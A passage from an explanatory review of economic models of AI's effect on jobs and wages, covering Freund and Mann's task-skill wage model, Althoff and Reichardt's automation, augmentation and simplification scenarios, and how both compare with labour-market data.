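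The researchers sorted about 19,000 O\*NET task statements into the 38 kinds by the skills the tasks require. A language model then estimated how workers in each of 93 occupation groups divide their time. Its estimates for the occupations and tasks in a German survey correlated strongly with what German workers had reported.

Nobody observes a worker's skill at each task, so Freund and Mann infer it from the pay and job choices of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018. In their example, software engineers and economists both write code, but economists also write prose. If someone has done both jobs, their pay as an engineer reveals their skill at coding, and their pay as an economist then reveals their skill at writing.

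Freund and Mann then automate a single task completely: processing and analysing records, which Eloundou and colleagues' ratings make the most exposed of the 38. They assume the machine is just good enough for firms to adopt it. Leaving chance aside, a worker's pay in the same occupation changes by

$$\Delta \ln w = \Delta\mu + a\,(\bar{s} - s^*),$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the same for everyone in the occupation and combines the displacement and productivity effects. The other term depends on the worker. In it, $a$ is the share of time the task took, $s^*$ is the worker's skill at it, and $\bar{s}$ is the worker's average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by time.

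Suppose office clerks spend 20 percent of their time on records, 50 percent on customers and 30 percent on coordinating with colleagues. One clerk has a skill of 1.0 at records and 0.2 at the other two tasks. Another has 0.2 at records, 1.0 with customers and 0.6 at coordination. If records are automated, the second term lowers the first clerk's pay by about 15 percent and raises the second clerk's by about 14 percent, although both would have the same exposure score.

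In the full simulation, average pay rises most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks. But the people who held those jobs before automation lose on average, and their losses are larger in more exposed occupations. Average pay rises largely because the mix of workers changes. People who were especially good with records leave for worse-paid jobs. Those who stay tend to gain, and so do newcomers whose weakness with records had kept them out.

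By these estimates, people differ more in their skill at handling records than in their skill at manual labour, so occupation averages are a worse guide to the effects of AI than to those of robots. Automating a task that everyone does about equally well changes little about who suits the job.

#### Too much movement

Freund and Mann assume that workers can change occupation freely. In their model, 18 percent of workers stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the data. The simulation therefore probably exaggerates how many people leave exposed occupations and how many replace them, and so also exaggerates the contrast between the average outcome in an occupation and the outcomes of its original workers. The two clerks in the example would still fare differently if neither of them could move.

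Other comparisons with data are mixed. People in the model who change occupation tend to choose one with similar tasks, as Gathmann and Schönberg found in Germany. The spread of wages is also about right, with a standard deviation of 0.70 against 0.60 in the data. But the paper reports that 81 percent of the variation in wages in the model is between occupations, compared with 28.5 percent in the data. Freund and Mann call this a good match, so they may have accidentally swapped the figures for variation between and within occupations.

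The 2025 version also holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so clerical work does not get cheaper when it becomes more productive. Freund and Mann (2026), a revised version of the paper, lets prices change and finds that moderate exposure benefits workers on average while high exposure harms them. Outcomes for individual workers within an occupation still vary widely, but the higher average pay in the most exposed occupations may depend on holding prices fixed.

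Kogan and colleagues found that newcomers gained from new technology while experienced workers lost, which partly supports the model's account of who wins and loses. The evidence on movement is less favourable. In Ahn and Carollo's data, highly exposed workers switch activities within their jobs, as the model implies, but they change jobs less often than before. If that continues as AI takes over whole tasks, the simulation will have been wrong to predict a large exchange of workers.

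### When AI makes a task easier

Althoff and Reichardt distinguish three things AI can do to a task. It can automate the task, augment it so that everyone does it faster, or simplify it so that people need less skill to do it.

Simplifying a task raises the productivity of workers who are underqualified for it. On O\*NET's seven-point scale, a worker whose skill is one level below what a task requires is 4.3 percent less productive at it. This penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a worker two levels below is 16 percent less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, productivity rises by about 4.5 percent for the worker who was one level below and by about 14 percent for the worker who was two levels below. A worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

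To estimate the penalty, the researchers used the pay, job histories and aptitude tests of Americans in the same long-running survey that Freund and Mann used. They asked language models to estimate, under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, how much time AI would save on each task, whether it could do the task alone and how far it would lower the skill required. In the moderate scenario, AI can automate 22 percent of tasks and saves an average of 25 percent of workers' time.

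Workers in the model choose an occupation each year by weighing pay, the chance to learn and the cost of switching, which is equivalent to losing 29 percent of pay. Prices adjust until customers buy exactly what each occupation produces.

| Scenario | Change in the 90–10 wage ratio | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | −13% | |
| Moderate progress | −24% | +28% |
| Rapid progress | −33% | |
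| Moderate progress, with adoption costs | −15% | +0.3% |

The 90–10 ratio is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th. Its fall depends almost entirely on simplification, without which inequality would rise slightly. Average pay rises mainly because of augmentation, which alone would raise it by 22 percent, while automation alone would raise it by 8 percent. Simplification alone would lower average pay by 3 percent, because workers in the model learn from tasks that are a little too hard for them and so learn less from easier ones.

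The 8 percent figure depends on Acemoglu's assumption that AI cuts the cost of an automated task by 27 percent. A smaller saving would make AI more like a so-so technology.

#### The cost of adoption

Adoption costs almost eliminate the gain in average pay. Althoff and Reichardt set these costs so that the model reproduces how many Americans used generative AI at work in 2024. The costs equal 28 percent of a worker's output for the quarter of people who learn most slowly and 22 percent for the quarter who learn fastest. They offset much of what AI adds for workers who adopt it and keep others from adopting it.

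This method counts every reason for not using AI as a cost, even when an employer simply had not bought it yet. The model also applies the cost in every period, although training and reorganisation are largely one-off expenses. The 0.3 percent is therefore probably too low for the long run, as Althoff and Reichardt also suggest. Repeating the estimate with later surveys would help, since wider use of equally capable AI would imply lower costs.

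#### Comparisons with data

The model predicts that 86 percent of workers stay in their occupation each year, close to the 90 percent in the data, but only because the researchers set the switching cost to match that rate. Its predictions of where workers move are a better test. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 for 22 broad occupation groups but only 0.20 for 93 detailed ones. The model is therefore better at predicting that a clerk will move into sales than at predicting which sales job the clerk will take.

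Job advertisements give some support to simplification. Since 2022, specialised vocabulary in advertisements has declined in the occupations that the researchers expected AI to simplify most, relative to other occupations, and there was no such difference before then. But advertisements describe what employers ask for, and their wording can change even if the work does not.

Althoff and Reichardt also point to radiologists, whose number grew by 23 percent between 2016 and 2024, compared with 10 percent for all workers, while their pay grew more slowly than average. This is consistent with the model but a weak test of it. The model predicts rising employment and roughly average pay growth for a group that also includes nurses and dentists, and the image-reading systems of those years were quite different from the generative AI in the scenarios.

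The evidence on beginners is harder to reconcile with the central result. If AI lowers the skill a job requires, people with little experience should find it easier to enter. In the payroll data of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, employers have hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. The model could still be right, because its main results describe the economy after it has fully adjusted, and AI may have automated beginners' tasks before simplifying the remaining work. But if simplification has the larger effect, these occupations should eventually open up to less skilled workers, and pay in them should fall relative to other occupations. If beginners remain excluded, or the gap between high and low pay widens as adoption spreads, that would count against the central result.

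### Opposite conclusions about low pay and social skills

In the network model, limited mobility mostly hurts workers in low-paid occupations, while in Althoff and Reichardt's model low-paid workers gain most. Much of the difference comes from the forecasts the researchers started with. Frey and Osborne's scores are highest in low-paid work, and when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced them with the 2018 machine-learning scores, the effect of limited mobility no longer depended on pay.

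The models also differ in the outcomes they include. The network model has unemployment but not pay, and the reverse is true of Althoff and Reichardt's model. A clerk who spends a year out of work and then earns more in construction would count as worse off in the first model and better off in the second.

The two wage models give conflicting predictions about which skills will pay. In the 2026 version of Freund and Mann's model, the return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls, because automating analysis leaves workers more time for dealing with people. Althoff and Reichardt find that verbal and social skills lose more value than mathematical and manual skills, because the language models they consulted predicted that AI would simplify writing and judgement more than repairing equipment. Within a few years, surveys that record both test scores and pay, like the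 one both teams used, could show which prediction is right.

Researchers could test these models sooner on earlier automation. They could start any of the models in 1990, enter the tasks that computers and robots later took over, and compare the simulated moves and wages with the records. A model that failed to predict the decline of clerical work, or put the displaced clerks in the wrong occupations, would be a poor guide to where workers will go after AI.
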